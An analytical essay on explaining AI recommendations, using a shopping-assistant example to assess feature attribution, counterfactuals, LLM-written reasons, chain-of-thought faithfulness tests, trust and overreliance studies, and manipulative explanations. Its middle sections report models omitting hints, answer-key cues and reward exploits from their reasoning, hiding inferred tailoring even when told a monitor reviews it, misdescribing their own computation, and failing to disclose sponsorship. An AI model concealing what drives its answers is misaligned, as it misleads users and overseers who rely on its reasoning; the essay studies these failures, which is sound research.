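The three shares add up to 0.60, the difference between the baseline score of 0.10 and the final score of 0.70. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require that a missing input gets no share, and that an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs. They prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet all three requirements.

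If the assistant explains that the headphones match the request, the explanation is true, since the match contributed 0.25 of the 0.60. But it omits the other 0.35, most of which came from the margin. With the margin at its baseline, the headphones would have scored 0.30, below the 0.50 they needed to be recommended.

The attribution could also mislead a customer who took the shares as a forecast. Subtracting the margin's share from the final score gives 0.45, which looks like a near miss. The real drop is larger because the late hour matters only in combination with a high margin. It leaves a well-matched product's score at 0.30 when the margin is at the baseline, but raises it from 0.50 to 0.70 when the margin is high. This pattern suggests that the model favours profitable products when a customer is shopping late. That may be what the customer would most like to know, but the attribution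 shows only "late-night browsing: 0.10".

Even an exact attribution cannot show what objective developers trained the ranking model for, because the formula contains only the model's scores. A model trained to predict purchases and one trained to predict profit would produce the same attribution if both gave the headphones these eight scores. The customer would learn that the match contributed 0.25, but not whether the score predicts purchases or profit.

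The attribution also doesn't explain the wording of the pitch. The ranking model produced its score before the language model wrote the pitch, so the shares cannot show why the assistant mentioned that only three pairs were left. Engineers who applied an attribution method to the language model might find that an instruction about urgency had a large share, but not why the retailer gave that instruction. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the chat model promoted sponsored books because the researchers had told it to. They had picked those books at random, so the books' features could not have explained why the model promoted those titles in particular.

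In practice, attributions are often inexact. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so a model with thirty inputs has more than a billion. Engineers therefore use approximations, many of which assume that the inputs vary independently of one another. This assumption would be wrong if, for example, better-matched headphones also tended to carry higher margins. Attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. If engineers compared the promoted pair only with products that had the same high margin, the margin's share would be zero. Bilal, Ebert and Lin (2025), in *LLMs for Explainable AI*, add that a slight change in the input can considerably alter a post-hoc explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Companies can also make post-hoc explanations look innocuous.

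### What would have changed the recommendation

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Yao and colleagues give the example of a bank telling a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had earned $10,000 more a year. Such explanations can help people act. They are also easier to verify than many others, because engineers can make the change and run the model again. To find one, engineers must decide which factors may vary and run the model repeatedly.

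The headphones have at least two true counterfactual explanations. The score would fall to 0.40 if the fit were at its baseline, and to 0.30 if the margin were at its baseline. Either change would have prevented the recommendation, whereas removing the late hour would have left the score exactly at the threshold of 0.50. The assistant could therefore truthfully tell the customer "We would not have shown you these if they had matched your request less well" or "We would not have shown you these if we earned less from them". Only the second would help the customer judge whose goal the recommendation serves, but the method does not rank it above the first.

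Some versions of the method could never find the explanation about the margin, because they consider only the user's own actions. Yao and colleagues describe earlier work that defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimal set of these actions whose removal would change the recommendation. Their own test also deletes items only from the user's history. The restriction makes sense, since users can change what they click on but not a retailer's margin. However, it also excludes everything the retailer did.

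### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can write explanations in fluent, personal prose. Zhang and Chen describe how early systems learned to do this by imitating customer reviews. But a review gives a customer's opinion of a product, not the recommender's reasons for suggesting it. *FIRE* (2025) collects example explanations from several such systems and finds vague sentiment, generic praise and irrelevant details.

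According to *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), some developers now fine-tune these models on explanations that people have annotated, and others use reinforcement learning to reward explanations that score well. Both methods can make explanations more appealing or relevant, but they don't guarantee faithfulness unless the annotators or the reward function had information about what produced each recommendation.

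Evaluations often miss this difference. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) observes that research on these explanations often reduces faithfulness to factual correctness, as though mentioning a product's real attributes were enough to justify recommending it. For example, *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders that use language models, defines faithfulness as accurately reflecting the rationale for the recommendation. But its automated check compares the explanation with the product's listed attributes, which measures what Herrera calls truthfulness. The sentence about the thirty-hour battery would pass if the battery really lasted thirty hours, even if only the margin had moved the headphones up the ranking.

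The language model may lack the information needed for a faithful explanation. If the ranking model passes on a product's name but no scores, the language model has to make up reasons from the product description and the customer's request. Even if the developer supplies the scores, the sponsorship and the customer's profile, the model might leave them out of its explanation. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tests twelve models, and in one scenario the user has asked to book a flight that isn't sponsored. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, brought up a sponsored alternative in only 11 of 100 trials, but in about six of those 11 it did not clearly disclose the sponsorship.

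The methods differ in how many of the five questions about a recommendation they can answer: why this item, how the system works, whose goal it serves, which tactic it uses, and what it has inferred about the user.

| Method | What it needs | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Similar customers or products | Ratings or purchases, and a measure of similarity | Why this item and roughly how the system works, provided the recommender relies on that similarity |
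| Feature attribution | A model to run repeatedly, the inputs for this case and a baseline | Why this item; signs of a seller's goal or an inference about the user, if these are among the inputs |
| Counterfactual | A model to run repeatedly and a list of factors that may vary | Why this item; signs of a goal or an inference, if these are on the list |
| Reasons from a language model | A prompt, which may include product data, the request, a profile and the retailer's instructions | Potentially all five, with no guarantee that the answers are faithful |

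### Testing the reasons that language models give

Many language models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that, without further checks, nobody should rely on these steps as a record of how the model reached its answer. They estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the technique do this.

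Barez and colleagues set out four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must make a difference to the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasoning rather than on an ulterior motive, and the reasoning must disclose every critical factor. The reasoning should also be sound, although they say this condition is not strict, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would itself contain bad reasoning. The explanation "It matches your request" fails the disclosure condition because it leaves out the profit margin that influenced the recommendation.

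Most tests add a cue that changes the model's answer and then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) starts with questions that the model answers correctly, then repeats each one with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. If it switches to that answer, the hint was very probably the cause, and faithful reasoning should mention its influence. The score is the proportion of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

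An early version, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), used a subtler cue. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researchers reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, even when they contained detailed arguments for a wrong answer.

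Reasoning models also often leave out what drove their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so thoroughness does not indicate faithfulness. After models learned to exploit hints for rewards in training, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

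Young then ran similar tests on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Across 498 multiple-choice questions, five kinds of written hint changed an answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The kind of hint made a large difference:

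| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% |

These figures are much higher than the ones from 2025, but they may not show much progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in this one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were broader and the model itself may have changed. The scores also depend heavily on the judging method. The percentages in the table come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure, which first searched for telltale phrases, put the professor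 hint at 97.3%, making it the most acknowledged of the five instead of the second least. A chain of thought that mentions the professor in passing would match a phrase search but might not show that the professor changed the answer.

Customers may not see the reasoning, and someone who read only the final answers would seldom learn about the hint. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young thinks the models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler explanation may be that answers to multiple-choice questions are brief and omit most of the reasoning anyway.

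### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model computes across many parts of a network at once, so describing that computation in a few sentences always leaves things out. At least 80% of the cases they examined counted as unfaithful on the hint test, so they tried other tests on the same cases.

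One test replaced the model's whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the reasoning had affected the answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. Another test trained the model to unlearn individual steps, and counted a step as faithful if unlearning it changed the answer. For one small Llama model, at least half of the cases the researchers could evaluate contained a faithful step.

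They also asked the same question many times, because if the reasoning had left out the hint only for brevity, some attempts should include it. For the professor hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgment in 16 attempts was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints in the metadata or in visual marks beside the options, extra attempts made little difference. Brevity therefore seems to explain some of the omissions but not all.

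Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and that a useful explanation does not have to describe every internal step. These points matter to researchers judging whether they can learn anything about a model from its chain of thought, but they would matter less to the customer who bought the headphones. The explanation "It matches your request" is true but incomplete, and it omits what the customer needs to see that the shop had its own reasons for the recommendation. Few customers would ask the assistant sixteen times in the hope of hearing about the shop's margin.

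Customers might instead ask the assistant afterwards how it chose. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues that compared this kind of explanation with the model's internal workings. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a memorised table for sums of numbers near 36 and numbers near 60. Nobody had given it a reason to hide this shortcut, but when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school.

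### Cues that the user did not type

Most hint tests put the cue in the user's message, but a shopping assistant gets much of its information from elsewhere. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle information about the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received either a plain summary of the user's political views or raw material, such as browsing history or emails, from which it had to infer them. This information came either in the user's message or through a tool, as though the model had looked it up.

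The researchers required the reasoning to include a stated intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference, a stricter standard than a mention of the cue. They tested 15 open-weight models, whose answers followed the preference in roughly half of the cases.

In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the tailoring less often when the model had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it. The reasoning also recorded it less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. This second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Raw material is harder to interpret than a summary, but that did not fully account for the first difference. Among pairs of equally clear cues, a plain summary still had an estimated advantage of 13 to 14 points.

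Simple instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer, the gap in unrecorded tailoring between preferences from a tool and preferences in the user's message narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because unrecorded tailoring became more common for preferences in the user's message, so the change was hardly an improvement. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning did not reliably close the gap either.

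Gema and colleagues' tests used questions of opinion, and the pattern might be different for headphones. But the shopping assistant would receive the signs that a customer decides quickly after 11 p.m. as raw browsing history from a database, the form of information that the models' reasoning mentioned least often in those tests.

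## Do explanations improve users' trust and decisions?

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. A true remark about the headphones' battery may help a frequent traveller choose well, even if the system ranked the headphones first for some other reason. It is also possible that a perfectly faithful explanation would help nobody. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on people to find out whether they improve decisions, and the answers depend heavily on what counts as an improvement.

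### What explanations of recommendations are for

A widely cited framework by Tintarev and Masthoff lists seven aims for explanations in recommender systems. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, summarise them roughly as follows.

| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Convey the reasoning behind the recommendation |
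| Scrutability | Let users adjust the system's profile of them |
| Trust | Increase users' confidence in the system |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to consider particular items |
| Effectiveness | Help users make good choices |
| Efficiency | Help users choose faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more enjoyable to use |

An explanation's persuasiveness can conflict with its effectiveness. A persuasive explanation makes users more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not the recommendation is good. An effective one helps users choose things they will still think are good after trying them. When a system recommends headphones that suit the customer, an explanation that leads to a sale can serve both aims. But if the headphones pinch after an hour, an effective explanation would mention that and probably lose the sale.

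Bilgic and Mooney proposed a way to measure this conflict in a 2005 paper on book recommendations, *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. A user rates an item after seeing only the explanation, and rates it again after trying it. The average difference shows how much the explanation oversells:

$$\text{overselling} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i - t_i)$$

Here e is the rating based on the explanation, t is the rating after the trial, and n is the number of pairs of ratings. Suppose four customers read about the headphones and expect to rate them 5, 5, 4 and 4 stars. After a month they rate them 4, 3, 4 and 3. The averages are 4.5 and 3.5, so the explanation oversold the headphones by one star. A negative result would mean that it undersold them. Zero is a good sign but not proof of effectiveness, because an explanation that oversells bad headphones and undersells good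 ones by the same amount also averages zero. Researchers therefore need to check how well the two ratings agree for each item.

A shop that compares explanations only by sales never collects the second rating. *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023) describes another way to detect the problem, an experiment that measures how often positively or negatively slanted explanations lead people to choose a worse recommendation over a better one. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (Hong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rahman and colleagues (2026) found in controlled studies that persuasive wording can make people choose lower-value options more often.

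Hong and colleagues ran something like the overselling test in a simulated market. Language models played the shoppers, the shoppers' assistant and six competing platforms. Each platform proposed a product and explained why it was suitable. Two of the six used confident, selectively positive language but could not invent product features. When the assistant had no record of earlier purchases, it ranked products from those two platforms first 73–78% of the time. In another version, a model compared each explanation with the shopper's later review, and the assistant could consult the results. The two platforms' share then fell to 36–41%, not far above the one-third expected if all six platforms came first equally often.

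The comparison scored explanations more on honesty than on customer satisfaction. In one case, a platform recommended a speaker to a guitarist but warned that it was a bass speaker and might sound different. The guitarist returned it because it lacked midrange bite, but the explanation was still rated highly reliable in the assistant's records because the warning had proved correct. When Hong and colleagues repeated the simulation with the platforms' catalogues swapped, using the records increased purchases of the product known to suit the shopper by two to three percentage points. No people took part, so these figures describe how language models respond to sales talk, and human shoppers might respond differently.

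### Explanations that nudge people towards greener products

Halimeh and colleagues tested explanations meant to persuade people to make greener choices. Across two randomised studies, 529 participants chose either an instant coffee or a hotel in Vienna. They first selected the features they wanted and ranked them by importance. A recommender then showed each person four options that matched their preferences as closely as possible. Two of the four also had a verified environmental feature, such as recyclable packaging or a sustainability certificate.

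A language model wrote an explanation for every option. In the baseline group, the explanations covered only how well each option matched the person's preferences. In the other three groups, the explanations of the two greener options also mentioned the environmental feature. One group read a plain description of the feature, such as recycled coffee packaging. Another read about its benefits, such as less landfill waste. The third read that many similar customers had chosen the product for this feature.

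| Explanation of the greener options | Chose a greener option | Usability of explanations (1–7) | Difficulty of choosing (1–7) | Satisfaction with choice (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | 5.34 | 3.60 | 5.78 |
| Plain statement | 54% | 5.81 | 3.39 | 5.85 |
| Benefits | 69% | 5.84 | 2.76 | 5.85 |
| Other customers' choices | 67% | 5.74 | 3.20 | 5.82 |

The ratings in the last three columns are adjusted for differences between the groups. The plain statement made people rate the explanations as more usable, but its effect on choices was too small to distinguish from chance. Stating the benefits more than doubled the odds of a greener choice compared with the baseline, and mentioning other customers raised those odds by 89%. A company that looked only at the usability ratings would have concluded that all three worked about equally well. The difficulty ratings would have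 been a better guide, because only the two groups whose choices changed found choosing significantly easier than the baseline group did.

These results establish persuasiveness but provide little evidence about effectiveness. The choices were hypothetical, so participants rated their satisfaction without drinking the coffee or staying in the hotel. The researchers also added a visual badge to the greener options in all three groups that read about the environmental feature, because text alone had much weaker effects in a pilot study. The badge can't account for the differences among those three groups, but the effects might have been smaller without it.

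Halimeh and colleagues checked whether each environmental claim matched the product's verified feature, and 99.2% did. But verifying that a coffee has recyclable packaging does not show that many customers chose it for that reason. An explanation could therefore pass this check and still persuade people with an unverified claim about other customers.

### Felt trust, acceptance and good decisions

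Studies of AI advice measure at least three outcomes. Felt trust is how much confidence users report having in a system. Acceptance is whether they follow its advice. Decision quality is how good their final choice is, regardless of whether they followed the advice.

Explanations tend to make users feel more trust in AI systems. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable AI systems were and how much users trusted them. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) reports that people trusted a code-review tool more when it gave reasons tied to specific code changes than when it gave no explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's trust in an AI system and their sense that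 they understood its decisions. That sense of understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the increase in trust (0.239 of a total effect of 0.255).

None of these results shows that the systems deserved the extra trust, and people may feel it without reading an explanation. Halimeh and colleagues mention research by Hirschmeier and Schoder on radio recommendations, in which users felt a sense of transparency and trust merely because they knew explanations were available.

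Higher acceptance can also coincide with worse decisions. Suppose the shopping assistant makes 100 recommendations, and 70 of them are right, meaning the customer would still be happy with the product a month later. Without explanations, customers accept 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%. Customers who reject a recommendation choose something else, and 60% of those choices turn out well. Explanations then raise the number of accepted recommendations from 71 to 84, but the expected number of good choices falls slightly, from 73.4 to 72.6.

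| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| All recommendations accepted | 71 | 84 |
| Good choices after a rejection | 60% of 29 = 17.4 | 60% of 16 = 9.6 |
| **Good decisions in total** | **56 + 17.4 = 73.4** | **63 + 9.6 = 72.6** |

The retailer sees acceptance rise from 71 to 84, but its customers end up slightly worse off. Their acceptance of wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance, has risen from 50% to 70%. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The explanations have moved customers away from it, since the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice has shrunk from 30 percentage points to 20.

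With better advice, the same explanations would help. Each additional right recommendation that customers accept replaces a 60% chance of a good choice with a certain one, a gain of 0.4. Each additional wrong one they accept throws that chance away, a loss of 0.6. Explanations add 10 acceptances per 100 right recommendations and 20 per 100 wrong ones. If R of the 100 recommendations are right, the change in good decisions is

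$$0.04R - 0.12(100 - R)$$

This is zero when R is 75. If 95 recommendations were right, explanations would raise the number of good decisions from 88.9 to 92.1. Customers would still accept 70% of the wrong recommendations, so the gain would come from complying more with an assistant that was usually right, not from getting better at spotting errors. If a manufacturer's payment then made the recommendations worse but left the explanations as convincing, that compliance would start to harm customers' decisions.

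### What happens when people receive advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of deceptive reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people agree with that AI more often would have raised their scores, whether or not it helped them recognise its mistakes.

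Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted parts of the review or gave a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

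On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw which words had most influenced it. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer generally made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it raised accuracy by five percentage points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of the AI's errors there.

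One version of the explanations showed the case for the AI's second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because those who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves. Explanations written by one of the researchers made no significant difference to accuracy either, although participants liked them. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

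Earlier research on recommenders and decision aids had similar findings. *A systematic review and taxonomy of explanations in decision support* (2020) describes an experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues in which explanations helped only when the system offered a correct recommendation.

Today's chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examined how such reasons affect people who don't know the answer. Each of 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The response came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.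 The explanations gave reasons to believe an answer and were not presented as descriptions of how a model had reached it.

| Share of participants who agreed with Theta | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| When Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

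The best format depends on how accurate the model is. Averaged over the model's right and wrong answers, participants' accuracy was 44.5% with the answer only, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, these figures would be 62.7%, 72.1%, 69.2% and 74.2%. An explanation would then help more than sources, because agreeing with the model would usually be correct. This projection is rough, since people might agree more often with a model they had learned was usually right.

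Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 27.6% of the time if it also gave an explanation. A shopping assistant could benefit from this effect when a follow-up question would expose a poor recommendation.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong and had provided sources, participants were right 37.0% of the time if they opened at least one and 24.2% if they opened none, though those who opened them may have been more careful to begin with. Several participants wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but a shop that linked only to glowing reviews might gain the same credibility without giving customers a way to discover its mistakes.

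In a smaller preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine took its responses to be at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. A customer may similarly take an argument for buying the headphones as an account of why the assistant chose them.

### What the combined evidence shows

Newer evidence has changed the conclusion about explanations drawn from combining many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Explaining the AI's output made no significant difference to either comparison, and the researchers suggested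 that their field should pay less attention to explanations.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated this analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. They had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. This time, the advantage over people alone was significantly larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

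That does not necessarily mean that explanations help people recognise bad advice. The advantage is over people working alone, and it was also larger when the AI outperformed them. In such cases, explanations could improve results simply by making people agree with the AI more often, as in the invented example where 95 of the 100 recommendations were right. The new analysis reports no corresponding benefit from explanations when the comparison is with the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

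The association may also have other causes, because the researchers did not randomly assign explanations across the 420 papers, and systems that gave explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and recommend controlled experiments. Still, the finding gives some reason to doubt that the earlier null result applies to generative AI. Both analyses mix very different tasks, so even a reliable average might not predict what happens in a particular shop or clinic.

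### When checking is easier than solving

Explanations are more likely to reduce overreliance when checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem alone. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, often unconsciously. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people little work. For example, reading an AI's argument about a passage of text can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

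A simple inequality captures part of the idea. Let p be the chance that the AI's advice is right and v the chance that the user is right after checking it. If a right answer is worth b to the user and checking costs c in time and effort, then checking is worthwhile when

$$(v - p)\,b > c$$

If checking raises the chance of being right from 80% to 95%, it is worth up to £1.50 of effort when a right answer is worth £10, but only up to 30p when a right answer is worth £2. Even when checking is worthwhile, a user may skip the explanation if working out the answer alone is just as easy.

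Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes had 10, 25 or 50 squares on each side. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy of 83.5% in pilot tests. In some conditions it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so a person could find the error by following the path.

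Without an explanation, people accepted wrong suggestions more often on medium mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the path as an explanation made no notable difference on small or medium mazes. On large mazes, where finding the exit unaided took the most effort, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the same path was written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people were as overreliant as they were with no explanation, because they had to trace it through the maze themselves. In an exploratory test on large mazes, the line showing the AI's path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

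In a study with 114 participants, overreliance was also lower when each correctly solved maze earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent. Prompts that make people think before they see an explanation can reduce overreliance too, but in these maze tasks people checked the AI's answers without such prompts when checking was easy enough or the reward was large enough.

Three of the twelve wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment were similarly easy to check because they contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at around 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. This is weaker evidence than the maze studies because the contradictions arose by chance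 and affected only a few questions. It also shows that many people overlook errors that a little arithmetic would reveal.

A harder task makes an explanation more useful only if the explanation makes the answer easier to check. Someone solving a large maze can check a highlighted path much faster than they could find one. But a fluent argument about an unfamiliar medical question may be as hard to check as the question is to answer. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that people became more willing to defer to convincing but wrong explanations as tasks got harder.

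The shopping assistant's possible explanations vary widely in how easily a customer can check them. A customer can confirm in a second that the headphones cost less than £80, and can compare the claimed battery life with an independent test in a few minutes. Without the shop's data, it is practically impossible to check "Customers like you loved these" or an attribution of 0.25 of a score to the seller's margin.

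The maze explanations worked whether or not they were faithful. A clear path to an exit proves that the exit is correct, however the AI found it. Likewise, to judge the battery's quality, a customer needs a good independent test more than an account of the ranking model. But the test would not show whether the manufacturer had paid for the recommendation.

### Matters of taste and habit

Whether an explanation counts as helpful can depend on how many of the options are good. A maze has one correct exit, but many pairs of headphones might suit the same customer. In a quiz with two possible answers, people who reject right advice are always wrong, and people who reject wrong advice are always right. With the acceptance rates from the invented example, explanations would raise the number of correct answers from 71 to 72. In the shop, the same rates lowered the number of good decisions from 73.4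 to 72.6, because customers who turned down a suitable pair could still find another. A quiz can't be used to measure how many good alternatives an explanation leads people to pass over.

People may also be better at checking advice about their own tastes. If the assistant explains that it chose these headphones because the customer likes heavy bass, the customer can tell at once whether that is true. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that when people were better than the AI at a task, people with AI help outperformed either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Customers who know their preferences better than the shop does might therefore be good at deciding when to ignore the assistant's advice. This is an extrapolation, because about 85% of the results in that analysis came from decisions among fixed options,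 and many of the experiments used questions that researchers could mark as right or wrong.

Knowing their own tastes protects people less when several options satisfy those tastes. In Halimeh and colleagues' experiment, all four options matched what people had asked for as closely as possible, yet rewording the environmental information raised the share of greener choices from 54% to 69%. Choosing the greener coffee was not an error, so this was not overreliance. The wording may have reminded some people of a value they already held, or it may have made a minor feature seem decisive. Counting right and wrong choices cannot distinguish these effects. People with stronger environmental values chose greener options more often, but the wording still had an effect after the researchers accounted for those values.

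The advice in the maze and quiz experiments also had no sponsor who would gain from a particular answer. Its mistakes came from the researchers' design or a model's limits, whereas a paid recommendation is more likely to err in the sponsor's favour. People who have learned to spot an AI's random mistakes might not notice a consistent bias towards one brand, especially if every recommended product is decent.

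It is even harder to tell whether advice about habits was good. A health coach's explanation for suggesting an evening walk may persuade someone on the first day, but the benefits could take months to appear. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their 2026 estimates do not establish effects on longer-term outcomes such as learning and keeping skills. The coach's developers could adapt the overselling test by asking users how worthwhile they expect the walks to be, then asking again after three months. People may then rate the walks highly partly because they have become used to them. Those who gave up in the second week may never answer the second survey, so the average would come mostly from people whom the advice suited.

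## Can an explanation itself manipulate?

Suppose someone with high blood pressure has asked a health coach for help lowering it. The coach may give a misleading explanation for good advice, or an accurate explanation for advice that mainly benefits someone else. Carli and colleagues treat both as manipulation. Their definition covers three situations, which differ in whether the explanation is accurate and whether the system still pursues the goal it agreed on with the user.

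In one case, the system still pursues the agreed goal, but its explanation is wrong or biased. The coach recommends a walk after dinner, which would help, and adds that evening walks lower blood pressure twice as much as morning ones. The developers made up that comparison because it gets people to walk.

In another case, the explanation is correct but the goal has changed. The developers now earn money each time someone opens the app, so the coach asks the user to record every meal. It explains that a food diary can show people how much salt they eat.

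Both faults can occur together. For example, a supplement company starts paying for mentions, and the coach recommends its capsules, falsely claiming that they work as well as blood pressure medication.

A fact-checker could catch the claims about walks and capsules but would find nothing wrong with the explanation for the food diary. Carli and colleagues contrast manipulation with persuasion, which they describe as a "resistible incentive". Persuasion starts from the user's stated goal and offers arguments for a way to reach it. The user can follow the advice, ignore it or act against it, and can still reconstruct how they decided. Someone who keeps the food diary could give a sensible account of their reasons for doing so. But the account would leave out why the coach suggested a diary instead of, say, a lower-salt weekly shopping list, which would have brought them back to the app less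 often.

The definition does not mention intentions, so a coach that repeated an outdated medical guideline its developers believed was correct would also count as manipulative. The definition therefore seems too broad. On Klenk's indifference view, for instance, developers who chose the guideline to inform people would be mistaken but not manipulative.

An explanation can also be biased by what it omits. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed 41 domain experts different explanations of the same model. Some explanations led experts to trust the model, even though experts found the model itself untrustworthy. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the warning did not prevent the effect.

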